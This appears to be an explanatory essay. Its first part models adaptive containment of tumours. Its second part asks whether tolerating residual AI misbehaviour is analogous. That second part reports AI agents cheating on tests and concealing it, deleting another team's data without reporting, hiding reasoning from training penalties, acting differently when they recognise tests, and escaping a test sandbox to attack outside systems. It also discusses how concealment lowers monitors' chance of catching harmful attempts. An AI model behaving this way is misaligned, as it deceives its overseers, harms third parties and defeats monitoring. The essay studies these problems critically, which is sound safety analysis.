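Containment is the better strategy when eradication would probably fail, sensitive cells strongly suppress resistant ones, and the patient can live safely with the contained tumour. Mathematical models make these conditions more precise and show cases in which containment would fail sooner than full dosing.

### Sensitive cells can produce resistant ones

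Sensitive cells hold resistant ones back by competing with them, but each time a sensitive cell divides, it has a small chance of producing a resistant mutant. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent When Resistance to It Threatens the Patient* (Hansen, Woods and Read, 2017) compares two idealised strategies to work out when the benefit of competition outweighs the harm from mutation. Aggressive treatment removes every sensitive cell at once. Containment removes just enough of them to keep the tumour at the largest size the patient can tolerate, the "acceptable burden". Under either strategy, treatment fails when the tumour outgrows that size.

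The more resistant cells there are, the more growth the sensitive cells prevent, while the supply of new mutants stays almost the same. At a certain number of resistant cells, the balance threshold, the two effects cancel out:

R_balance = ε(1 − δP) / [(1 − c_I)(1 + c_C)δ]

Here ε is the fraction of sensitive cells' offspring that become resistant, P is the acceptable burden, and δ is the strength of competition. The other two symbols describe the cost of resistance: c_I is the fraction by which it slows a cell's growth, and c_C is how much more strongly crowding affects a resistant cell. If resistance has no cost, both are zero. Writing K for the carrying capacity, which equals 1/δ, then gives

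R_balance = ε(K − P)

If a tumour starts with more resistant cells than this threshold, containment lasts longer than aggressive treatment. If it starts with fewer, either strategy may last longer, because the sensitive cells speed up resistance at first and slow it down later. If the acceptable burden is below the threshold, containment always fails sooner.

In a tumour with a carrying capacity of 10 billion cells, an acceptable burden of 1 billion, and a mutation chance of one in a million, the balance threshold is 9,000 resistant cells. If uncrowded cells increase by 2% a day and none die naturally, then with 50,000 resistant cells at the start, competition prevents about 100 new resistant cells a day and mutation adds 18, so the sensitive cells help. With 100 resistant cells at the start, mutation still adds 18 a day but competition prevents only one every five days, so the sensitive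 cells do more harm than good.

The next table shows how long each strategy would last, and repeats the calculation for a patient who can tolerate 5 billion cells.

| Acceptable burden | Balance threshold | Resistant cells at the start | Aggressive treatment fails | Containment fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9,000 | 50,000 | Day 500 | Day 549 |
| 1 billion | 9,000 | 100 | Day 811 | Day 762 |
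| 5 billion | 5,000 | 50,000 | Day 610 | Day 1,142 |
| 5 billion | 5,000 | 100 | Day 921 | Day 1,380 |

Containment does worse than aggressive treatment only in the second row. In the last row it does much better, even though the tumour again starts below the threshold, because a tumour that fills half of the available space crowds its resistant cells much more. Hansen and colleagues also found the largest gains at high burdens. If the acceptable burden was 80% of the size at which a resistant tumour would stop growing by itself, containment could last more than 2.5 times as long as aggressive treatment.

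### The general case for containment

Viossat and Noble (2021), in *A theoretical analysis of tumour containment*, proved a broader result that does not depend on a particular equation for tumour growth. They made four main assumptions:

- Sensitive cells multiply without the drug, and higher doses slow them down or kill them.
- The drug has no effect on resistant cells.
- The more sensitive cells there are, the more slowly resistant cells grow.
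- Mutations after the start of treatment are too rare to matter.

The best way to stop a tumour growing past a chosen size is therefore to hold it at exactly that size for as long as some sensitive cells remain. Among treatments that eventually remove all the sensitive cells, the worst is to remove them at the start. The drug doesn't affect resistant cells, so only competition from sensitive cells slows them, and that competition is strongest when there are as many sensitive cells as the size limit allows.

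The proof gives no size for the benefit, which depends on how the tumour grows. Viossat and Noble mostly used the Gompertz model, in which growth slows steadily as the tumour gets larger. In that model, ideal containment at the initial size delays progression, compared with the immediate removal of all sensitive cells, by a factor of

x / ln(1 + x), where x = ln(N₀/R₀) / ln(K/N₀)

N₀ is the initial number of cells and R₀ the initial number of resistant ones. Their main example has 10 billion cells, 230,000 of them resistant, and a carrying capacity of 2 trillion. That makes x about 2, and containment lasts 1.8 times as long (340 days instead of 186).

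Real doses have an upper limit, so neither ideal treatment is possible. The next table gives their results for the same tumour with a limit on the dose.

| Treatment | Tumour exceeds its initial size | Tumour exceeds 7 times that size | Tumour reaches a lethal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose throughout | Day 236 | Day 314 | Day 463 |
| Containment at the initial size | Day 318 | Day 418 | Day 568 |
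| Drug on and off, between half and all of the initial size | Day 317 | Day 398 | Day 547 |
| Containment at 7 times the initial size | At once | Day 580 | Day 767 |

The third row shows the pilot's 50% rule. In the model, this rule delays progression by about a third, whereas the men in the pilot went more than twice as long as the controls without progressing. Viossat and Noble did not fit their model to data from those men, so the two results are compatible. But if competition alone produced the pilot's gap, competition must have been much stronger in those men than in the model.

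Letting the tumour grow sevenfold before treating it gives the longest survival in the table, but starting there would be reckless because nobody knows in advance what size a given patient can tolerate. Viossat and Noble recommend first testing containment at the initial size or lower.

Their fourth assumption conflicts less than it seems to with the work of Hansen and colleagues, in which mutation can decide the outcome. A tumour that has grown to a billion cells has already had many chances to produce resistant mutants. A standard formula that Viossat and Noble use gives about 20,700 of them at a mutation chance of one in a million, if resistance doesn't reduce a cell's fitness. That is above the threshold of 9,000 in the earlier example, and a tumour with only 100 resistant cells would be unusual.

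Drugs that themselves cause resistance are a more serious problem. If one in a thousand new cells became resistant, containment in the first row of the earlier table would fail on day 381 instead of day 549, while aggressive treatment would still last 500 days. Hansen and colleagues suggest using such drugs aggressively unless resistant cells are already common. Viossat and Noble checked that random mutations make little difference to their results, but did not study mutations caused by treatment.

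### How crowded is the tumour?

Containment achieves little if sensitive and resistant cells barely compete, and the predicted strength of competition depends on the model. In Viossat and Noble's example, the tumour fills only 0.5% of its carrying capacity. Removing the sensitive cells makes the resistant ones grow three times as fast under the Gompertz model, but only 0.5% faster under the logistic model, which the Lotka–Volterra equations extend to several cell types. Containment would be almost useless under the logistic model.

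*Turnover modulates the need for a cost of resistance in adaptive therapy* (Strobl, West and colleagues, 2021) simulated the pilot's 50% rule with a logistic model and no cost of resistance. When 1% of the cells were resistant at the start, adaptive therapy delayed progression by 3 to 104 days, depending mainly on how crowded the tumour was. With 0.1% resistant cells, the gain was 19 to 211 days. With 10%, there was no gain, because the tumour never shrank by half, so treatment never paused.

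Doctors cannot measure the carrying capacity of a patient's tumour. *Foundations of Adaptive High-Level Tight Control of Prostate Cancer* (Phan, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Moffitt team's early simulations for starting every patient's tumour at about half its capacity, which guaranteed that adaptive therapy would look very effective. The paper warns that if a tumour is far from capacity and has similar numbers of drug-sensitive and resistant cells, an adaptive schedule can favour the resistant ones.

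Containment may also work less well against metastatic cancer, which consists of several separate tumours. Browning and colleagues note that PSA reflects all of a man's tumours together, while their model has every cell competing in a single space. Sensitive cells in one bone can hardly crowd resistant cells in another. If one of a man's tumours is entirely resistant, keeping sensitive cells alive elsewhere may do nothing to slow it.

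Containment can also do worse than full dosing if tumours grow faster per cell as they get larger, according to Viossat and Noble. In such tumours, cells help one another more than they compete, so a large sensitive population would be a disadvantage.

### Why a cost of resistance helps but is not essential

Sensitive cells can slow the growth of resistant ones by competing for space and nutrients, even if both are equally fit without the drug. The early case for adaptive therapy relied on resistant cells being less fit, but Strobl and colleagues found that containment didn't require this in tumours close to their carrying capacity. In less crowded tumours, resistant cells might need to be less fit for containment to achieve a worthwhile delay.

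Drug resistance slows the growth of cancer cells in some conditions but not in others. In one experiment, breast cancer cells resistant to the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin divided half as fast as sensitive ones. But when Strobl and colleagues grew such cells in three-dimensional clusters, the resistant ones grew faster, and lost that advantage only when the medium contained less glucose. Resistance that slows growth in the laboratory may therefore not do so inside a patient.

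It also matters how resistance handicaps a cell. If resistance halves a cell's growth rate, the balance threshold in the earlier example doubles from 9,000 to 18,000, because slower-growing resistant cells need less suppression while sensitive cells still produce new mutants at the same rate. If resistance instead doubles a cell's sensitivity to crowding, the threshold falls to 4,500. Viossat and Noble also found that a lower growth rate delays progression by the same proportion under both strategies, whereas greater sensitivity to crowding favours containment.

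Turnover, the rate at which tumour cells die and others replace them, can make a small growth disadvantage matter much more. Crowding reduces the number of new cells but, in the model that Strobl and colleagues used, it doesn't change the number that die. In a crowded tumour, births may barely keep up with deaths, and the disadvantage can then turn growth into decline.

The next table illustrates this for a tumour at 75% of its carrying capacity, using their growth rate for prostate cancer cells of 2.7% a day without crowding. The cost of resistance is a 20% lower birth rate, and turnover means that 0.6% of cells die each day.

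| Resistant cells | In the crowded tumour | Once the sensitive cells are gone |
|---|---|---|
| No cost, no turnover | Double in 103 days | Double in 26 days |
| Cost only | Double in 128 days | Double in 32 days |
| Turnover only | Double in 924 days | Double in 33 days |
| Cost and turnover | Halve in 1,155 days | Double in 44 days |

Crowding slows the resistant cells fourfold when there is no cell turnover, whether or not resistance carries a growth penalty. With turnover, crowding slows them 28-fold, and adding the penalty makes them decline. *Spatial structure impacts adaptive therapy by shaping intra-tumoral competition* reports the same pattern in a model that tracks individual cells. Without turnover in that model, a growth penalty delayed progression on both schedules but added little to the suppression of resistant cells.

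In other models, the fitness penalty of resistance has a larger effect. A review, *Darwinian Approaches for Cancer Treatment*, describes a colorectal cancer model in which adaptive therapy had a negligible advantage unless sensitive cells were substantially fitter than resistant ones. *In Silico Investigations of Multi-Drug Adaptive Therapy Protocols* compared tumours with high and low turnover but the same doubling time, and found that the fitness penalty generally mattered more than turnover. Part of the apparent benefit of turnover may therefore come from slower overall growth.

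Strobl and colleagues also report evidence from 67 men on intermittent androgen deprivation that tumour cell turnover interacts with the fitness penalty of resistance. However, they inferred both by fitting their model to PSA records, and different combinations of parameter values often fit such records equally well.

### When a cure is possible

Aggressive treatment can cure a tumour that has no resistant cells, and containment would give up that chance. In the earlier example with an acceptable burden of 5 billion cells, containment would fail after about 1,380 days even if the tumour began with no resistant cells, because the surviving sensitive cells would eventually produce resistant ones.

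A cure may be possible even when a few resistant cells exist, because a small population can die out by chance. Hansen and Read (2020), in *Cancer therapy*, give the probability that a single resistant cell and its descendants will die out, without competition, as the cell's death rate divided by its birth rate. If the death rate is 90% of the birth rate, that probability is 90%. The chance that all the lines die out is about 35% for ten such cells (0.9¹⁰) and 0.5% for 50.

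Hansen and Read then compare average survival, assuming that patients die soon after progression and that a cure restores a normal lifespan. On average, containment gives a longer life only if it multiplies the time to progression by more than

1 + p(L/T − 1)

where p is the chance of a cure, L is the patient's normal remaining lifespan, and T is the time to progression when aggressive treatment fails. Suppose that p is 10% and T is two years. An old man with six years of normal life left would need containment to last more than 2.4 years, whereas a child with 70 years left would need more than 8.8. An average may not reflect what a patient wants, though, and some people would prefer a dependable extra year to a small chance of a cure.

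The same trade-off can make short trials misleading. In some of Hansen and Read's simulations, containment left more patients free of progression at three years, but aggressive treatment left more free of progression at five and ten years because it had cured some of them. A trial that stopped at three years would have favoured the wrong strategy for anyone who mainly wanted a cure. This is a minor concern in metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer, where current drugs offer almost no chance of a cure.

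### The risk of carrying a larger tumour

Time to progression measures when doctors lose control of a tumour but leaves out the harm it does before then. A contained tumour may spread to new places, cause severe weight loss or give rise to more aggressive cells, as Viossat and Noble acknowledge. Even if the daily risk is small, it adds up over the years that containment is supposed to last.

Browning and colleagues tried to measure this trade-off. They assumed that cells spread from the tumour's surface, so the daily risk of metastasis is proportional to tumour size to the power of two-thirds. Under that assumption, a tumour held at 75% of its original size has nearly four times the daily risk of one that treatment has shrunk to 10%.

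In simulations of one patient, the pilot's 50% rule delayed progression in essentially every run but delayed metastasis in only 27%. Continuous dosing also did better at delaying metastasis across the whole simulated group, including the patients who would eventually progress. Most of the simulated patients did not progress on either schedule during the period studied, so containment would have left them with a larger tumour and no benefit.

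These results show that the ranking of the two strategies can reverse, but they don't show that it does in real patients. Browning and colleagues chose the rate of metastasis for illustration rather than estimating it from data. At that rate, a tumour at its carrying capacity would spread after 100 days on average, usually long before delaying resistance could bring any benefit. At a much lower rate, containment could do better on metastasis too, because it postpones the uncontrolled growth that follows resistance.

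The men in the Moffitt pilot already had metastases, so the danger was further spread, pain or fractures. Their longer survival is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison was not randomised. Taking less drug also reduces side effects, a benefit to weigh against the risks of a larger tumour.

### Late decisions and inaccurate measurements

Containment requires doctors to know roughly how large the tumour is and to act in time. A constant low dose wouldn't require either, and in Viossat and Noble's simulations the best constant dose delayed progression almost as long as containment (303 days compared with 318). But the right dose differs between patients and can't be known beforehand, and a slightly wrong dose can do much worse. With containment, doctors can find a suitable dose by trial and error, adjusting treatment as they measure the tumour.

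Those measurements need not be perfect. Browning and colleagues simulated monthly treatment decisions based on unreliable PSA readings. The tumour was often outside the intended range of 50% to 100% of its original size, yet in the patient they studied most closely, the median time to progression was about the same as with exact measurements. Testing more often would only partly help, because errors in PSA can last for months.

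The harm from stopping the drug late depends on how much the schedule relies on competition. In Viossat and Noble's main example, resistant cells grow 13% faster when the tumour is at half its initial size than when it is at full size, and 43% faster when it is at a tenth, so stopping late shortens control gradually. In the Moffitt team's model, by contrast, resistant cells can switch from shrinking to growing soon after PSA has halved. A doctor who hopes to eliminate the resistant cells therefore needs much better timing than one who hopes to gain a few months.

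Phan and colleagues propose keeping the tumour within a narrower range by restarting the drug when PSA is above its original level and stopping it again after only a small fall. They fitted a model to the records of 32 patients and concluded that this schedule could have turned the cancer into a chronic condition in 19. But their model leaves out new resistance, and men on this schedule would carry a larger tumour than they started with.

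Viossat and Noble's simulations suggest that the narrower range itself adds little. Keeping the tumour between 80% and 100% of its initial size delayed progression by 325 days, compared with 317 for the 50% rule. Even well-timed cycles may only postpone failure. In *Optimal control to reach eco-evolutionary stability in metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, each period on the drug left the simulated tumours a little more resistant. They stayed within a size limit for an average of 816 time units on adaptive therapy and 667 on the maximum dose.

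### Containing first and attempting a cure later

The Moffitt team has suggested using the two strategies in sequence, containing a tumour until its resistant cells have almost disappeared and then treating aggressively to remove the sensitive ones. This can work only if the resistant population shrinks during containment, which is a much stronger requirement than slower growth.

In Viossat and Noble's model, a tumour can be contained indefinitely only if sensitive cells inhibit resistant cells more than resistant cells inhibit each other, and if the competition coefficient exceeds the resistant cells' carrying capacity divided by the size at which doctors hold the tumour. In their example, with a carrying capacity of 2 trillion cells and a tumour held at 70 billion, the coefficient would have to be about 29. The Moffitt team's fitted value of 6 is high enough in its own model only because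 the modelled tumours fill more than a sixth of their carrying capacity.

If the resistant cells keep multiplying, waiting makes a cure less likely. In the earlier example of ten resistant cells with a 35% chance of dying out, doubling to twenty would reduce that chance to 12%.

Another proposal is extinction therapy, which Molnárová and colleagues describe as giving a second treatment when the tumour is at its smallest, to push it below the size from which it can recover. The second treatment would have to kill cells that survived the first. The plan also conflicts with containment, because it starts by shrinking the tumour as far as possible, which leaves resistant cells with few competitors if the second treatment fails.

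The case for switching from containment to the maximum dose may be stronger when resistance is only partial, because full doses can still slow the resistant cells and competition is not the only way to control them. Viossat and Noble found that switching before low-dose containment fails can be better than containment alone, but the best time to switch remains an open question.

### The conditions for containment

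Taken together, the models favour containment when a tumour meets six conditions:

1. **A cure is unlikely.** The patient gives up little by not attempting one. Metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer meets this condition.
2. **Some cells are already resistant, but only a small minority.** With none, full treatment may cure the patient, and with too many, the drug cannot shrink the tumour enough to allow a pause.
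3. **Sensitive cells substantially slow the growth of resistant ones.** They must share crowded space or scarce nutrients. The pilot did not measure this.
4. **Sensitive cells rarely become resistant.** This includes resistance that the drug itself causes.
5. **The patient can safely carry the tumour for years.** The harm it does in that time must be smaller than the benefit of keeping the drug effective.
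6. **Doctors can track the tumour and respond in time.** They need a reasonably reliable measure, and a drug that still works when they restart it.

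## Is containing a tumour a credible model for tolerating residual AI misbehaviour?

Containing a tumour is mostly not a credible model for tolerating residual AI misbehaviour. Containment depends on drug-sensitive cells holding back resistant ones, and nobody has shown that visible misbehaviour in an AI system holds back hidden misbehaviour. In the closest experiments, cheating that went unpunished led to worse conduct. The comparison is still useful as a warning about measurement, because training hard against misbehaviour can leave some that tests miss.

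Residual AI misbehaviour is unwanted conduct, such as cheating on tasks or concealing failures, that remains in an AI system after training against it. Some writers have likened cancer cells to misaligned AI agents, but no published work seems to propose adaptive therapy as a way of managing AI misbehaviour. The comparison here therefore combines findings that researchers reported for other reasons.

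### The case for tolerating some misbehaviour

The best-measured example is reward hacking, in which an AI system passes the check on a task by cheating. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

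Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Training can greatly reduce misbehaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written principles against covert actions, which are deliberate attempts to withhold or distort information that matters to the task. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests. Researchers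 have also found that penalising visibly bad reasoning can teach a model to hide that reasoning and continue misbehaving.

Pressure can change the type of cheating as well as the amount. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 hacking puzzles under three sets of instructions. These gave no warning against cheating, gave a plain warning, or threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% of attempts (about 167 of 506) with no warning to 8.5% (43) with the threat. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for published answers towards probing the test's own files and settings.

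In the strongest version of the proposal, a developer sets a ceiling for the rate of measured misbehaviour, trains against the misbehaviour when the rate passes that ceiling, and stops well before the rate reaches zero. The developer can recognise and count most of the misbehaviour that remains. Further training would lower the measured rate, but it might do so by removing only the misbehaviour that was easy to see.

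Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives reasons to think that such a remainder could be fairly safe. A fitness-seeking AI mainly wants reward or success, often just on its current task. People can usually satisfy it easily, and it has less reason to coordinate its behaviour across tasks than an AI with larger ambitions. People will also probably notice its misbehaviour, at least at first, whereas a more ambitious AI would have more reason to behave well until it had a chance to achieve its aims.

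The next table matches the parts of the proposal to those of adaptive therapy.

| In the patient | In the AI system |
|---|---|
| Sensitive cells | Misbehaviour that tests detect and training reduces |
| Resistant cells | Misbehaviour that tests miss, so that training does not reach it |
| The drug | Training against misbehaviour |
| PSA | The measured rate of misbehaviour |
| Competitive release | Hidden misbehaviour spreading because the visible kind has gone |

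The case for restraint depends mainly on competitive release. Hard training will tend to leave the misbehaviour it cannot reach, just as a drug leaves resistant cells. That alone is no reason to train less, because hidden misbehaviour is better than the same amount plus a lot of visible misbehaviour. Tolerating visible misbehaviour makes sense only if it suppresses the hidden kind, or if removing it does other damage.

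### Competition between visible and hidden misbehaviour

The most relevant experiment comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and the model learned to cheat, as they expected.

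Other misbehaviour rose sharply at the point in training when the model learned to cheat. If visible cheating suppressed worse conduct, it should have stayed level or fallen. The model pretended to share its developer's aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Faisal reports that further Anthropic research, published in August 2026, also found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to become more seriously misaligned.

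Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
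| New problem, after an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% |
| New problem, after an empty record on an earlier one | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, a neighbour's cheat | 44% |
| In the same networks, no cheating neighbour | 2% |

The proposal depends on keeping the tolerated misbehaviour below a ceiling, which is difficult if one accepted cheat can lead most of a team to cheat and can affect their next task. Spreading does not by itself rule out the comparison with tumours, because sensitive cells also multiply and can still suppress resistant ones. Vaid's agents were copying cheats they could see, so the results are not direct evidence about hidden misbehaviour.

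The best reply for a defender comes from the way reinforcement learning works. A behaviour spreads in training if it earns more than the average. If an easy, visible cheat already earns full reward, a hidden cheat has little advantage over it. Once the developer penalises the visible cheat, the hidden one has a bigger advantage. The replicator equation, a standard model in evolutionary game theory that simple forms of reinforcement learning roughly follow, can illustrate this:

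dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is the share of attempts that use strategy i, f_i is the average reward for that strategy, and f̄ is the average reward across all attempts. Suppose 1% of attempts use a hidden cheat, which always earns a reward of 1. An honest attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A visible cheat earns 1 if the developer tolerates it and 0 if not. The last column of the table gives the hidden cheat's growth rate, f_i − f̄.

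| Visible cheating | Honest attempts that succeed | Average reward | Growth rate of hidden cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of attempts, tolerated | 50% | 0.655 | 0.345 |
| 30% of attempts, penalised | 50% | 0.355 | 0.645 |
| None, replaced by honest work | 50% | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| None, replaced by honest work | 90% | 0.901 | 0.099 |

Penalising visible cheating nearly doubles the growth rate of hidden cheating in this example, which looks much like competitive release, so the defender can point to a real mechanism. But hidden cheating grows in every row, because no other strategy earns more. Tolerating visible cheating can slow that growth but never reverse it, and in the first row visible cheating grows as fast as hidden cheating, at the expense of honest work.

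Honest work can also hold back hidden cheating, much as sensitive cells hold back resistant ones. In the last row, hidden cheating grows less than a third as fast as it does when the developer tolerates visible cheating, because an honest attempt usually earns full reward anyway. Doctors have no substitute for sensitive cells, but a developer can try to make honest work succeed more often, for example by removing impossible tasks from training.

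Kouremetis's results do not settle whether forms of cheating compete with each other. A shift towards probing files would appear even without competition if the warnings simply worked better against web searches. Competitive release would require file probing to become more common because the searches had stopped. Four models cheated more after a warning, but the warnings named the kinds of files and settings that the models must not read, so the models may have learned from them where to look. The warnings were also changes to instructions, whereas the proposal is about training.

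### The cost of concealment

When resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones without the drug, a break from treatment lets the sensitive cells recover their share of the tumour. A pause in training has no such effect on a model, because its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these normally stay fixed once training stops. A model that has learned to conceal its cheating will not go back to cheating openly just because the developer stops penalising it.

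Concealment could still fade if the developer kept training the model for other purposes and hiding was a disadvantage in that training. Hiding a cheat might be a disadvantage because the model has to work out what the checker looks for and produce a convincing cover story, which takes reasoning it could have used on the task.

That disadvantage probably shrinks as models improve, because more capable models can recognise tests more easily. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a test telling the model that the test was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%, while that of its successor, Fable 5.2, fell from 34% to 7%.

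The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The fall may not be concealment, because Fable 5.2 might have taken the line as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can start behaving differently in tests from one release to the next.

Anthropic's own audits suggest a similar trend. In these audits, tools examine a model's internal activity, and an AI judge then rates whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so the 43% is not a rate of concealment.

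A defender could reply that developers can make concealment disadvantageous, which oncologists cannot do for drug resistance. For example, they could give a model some reward for admitting that it had cheated and none if they caught it hiding a cheat. That might work, but only if they catch enough hidden cheats that admitting earns more on average than hiding. If an undetected cheat earns 1, a detected one earns 0 and an admission earns 0.3, hiding earns less on average only if the developer catches more than 70% of hidden cheats. A higher reward for admissions would lower that threshold, but it would also make cheating and confessing more attractive than honest failure.

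### A marker that misses hidden cases

Measured cheating rates, like PSA, can miss cases. AISI uses an AI monitor to read the full record of each model's reasoning and actions, and checks the monitor against cheating that people have identified by hand. Because the monitor may still miss cases, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. The US standards agency, NIST, similarly cautions that its own figures count what its tool detected and do not establish how a model behaves in general.

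Estimates can also differ widely between methods. Kouremetis notes that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its records from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Dreadnode's baseline figure was 33.0% on Cybench puzzles of medium difficulty. Dreadnode tested different models, let them search the web and counted failed attempts to cheat, and these differences, rather than missed cases, may explain much of the gap. But a developer would set a very different ceiling depending on which figure it used.

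Searches for misbehaviour can miss serious cases. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and reported three incidents in which models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, unnoticed since January, in a set of transcripts the search had left out. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Finding four break-ins among so many records is impressive, but quietly poor work may be harder to detect because it may not leave traces such as web addresses, as a break-in does.

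A small example shows how a measured rate can mislead. Suppose that tests catch every visible case and one in ten hidden ones.

| Cases per 100 tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 20 | 1 |
| Hidden | 5 | 8 |
| Actual total | 25 | 9 |
| Measured total | 20.5 | 1.8 |

Measured misbehaviour falls by 91% and actual misbehaviour by 64%, while hidden misbehaviour rises by 60%. The example supports the defender's worry about hard training, but it is equally a problem for containment, because a developer who wanted to stop training before hidden cases began to rise would need to know how many there were.

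METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined how well Anthropic could rule out such problems and reported its findings in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report, so it is not an independent measurement of the models' behaviour.

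One reasonable answer for a defender is to build better markers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts a set of programming tasks by planting cheats that software can detect without a human or AI judge. This gives a more reliable count of the planted cheats, including ones that the instructions do not mention. It does not count cheats that nobody planted, and a model that recognises a planted cheat can avoid it.

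The other answer is that safety may not require a count at all. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a misbehaving model would probably try something harmful many times, that many attempts would happen where monitors operate, and that catching one would be enough for staff to respond. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − mc)ⁿ

where m is the share of attempts in monitored places, c is the chance that a monitor catches such an attempt, and n is the number of attempts. With m at 50%, c at 20% and 20 attempts, the chance is about 88%. If the model conceals its actions well enough to reduce c to 1%, it is about 10%.

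The argument therefore works only for clumsy misbehaviour, not for the well-hidden kind that worries the defender. Independence is also doubtful, because every copy of a model may exploit the same blind spot. Anthropic's own case rests on the claim that its models are unlikely to be very good at evading oversight, and its report lists as a limitation that they might be.

### How gradual and reversible the harm is

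Containment also requires the harm to stay tolerable, and most reported AI misbehaviour is minor. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. An AI classifier rated the harm in each.

| Harm | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Negligible: no real damage | 40.7% |
| Minor: recoverable loss | 38.1% |
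| Significant: real cost to recover | 17.1% |
| Severe: irreversible or critical | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 0.7% |

Nearly four in five of the reported incidents caused no lasting damage, which is the best evidence here for tolerance. But if each incident independently has a 3.4% chance of being severe, 20 incidents have about an even chance of including at least one severe case. Nobody has verified the reports, and they are not a random sample. People are probably more likely to post about dramatic failures, which would inflate the severe share, and they cannot post about failures they never notice.

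Holding a tumour at its original size limits the harm it can do. Holding an agent's cheating rate at 1% does not, because the rate is the same whether the agent cheats on a practice exercise or on a task that affects thousands of people. An agent can also suddenly gain access to a company's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents cheated on a cybersecurity test and harmed outsiders in the same episode. They escaped the test's closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

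A similar problem occurred when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

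These incidents are especially awkward for the proposal because Anthropic already knew of the faults behind them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's tests. It had not adopted containment as a strategy, but it was living with known faults whose consequences then turned out to be worse.

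A defender of containment would say that it was done badly here, since the models had internet access and no safeguards. This is partly right, because a fault that is harmless inside a closed test can be dangerous outside it, and proper containment would include barriers between the two. But the same defence could excuse almost any failure, much as the Moffitt team could blame stopping treatment too late when men's cancers progressed.

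The tolerable amount of misbehaviour also shrinks as models become more capable. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stayed constant, because more capable models could find cheats that are harder to detect and do more harm. METR's reviewers attributed the low risk mainly to limited abilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" that month. A developer would need to revise the acceptable amount of misbehaviour with every new model, whereas the patient's body roughly fixes the tumour burden a doctor can accept.

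### Whether a cure exists

Metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer can almost never be cured, but AI developers have more options. They can repair the tasks and checks that rewarded cheating, train again from an earlier version, or decide not to release the model. In their experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing cheating during training also prevented the wider misconduct it otherwise caused.

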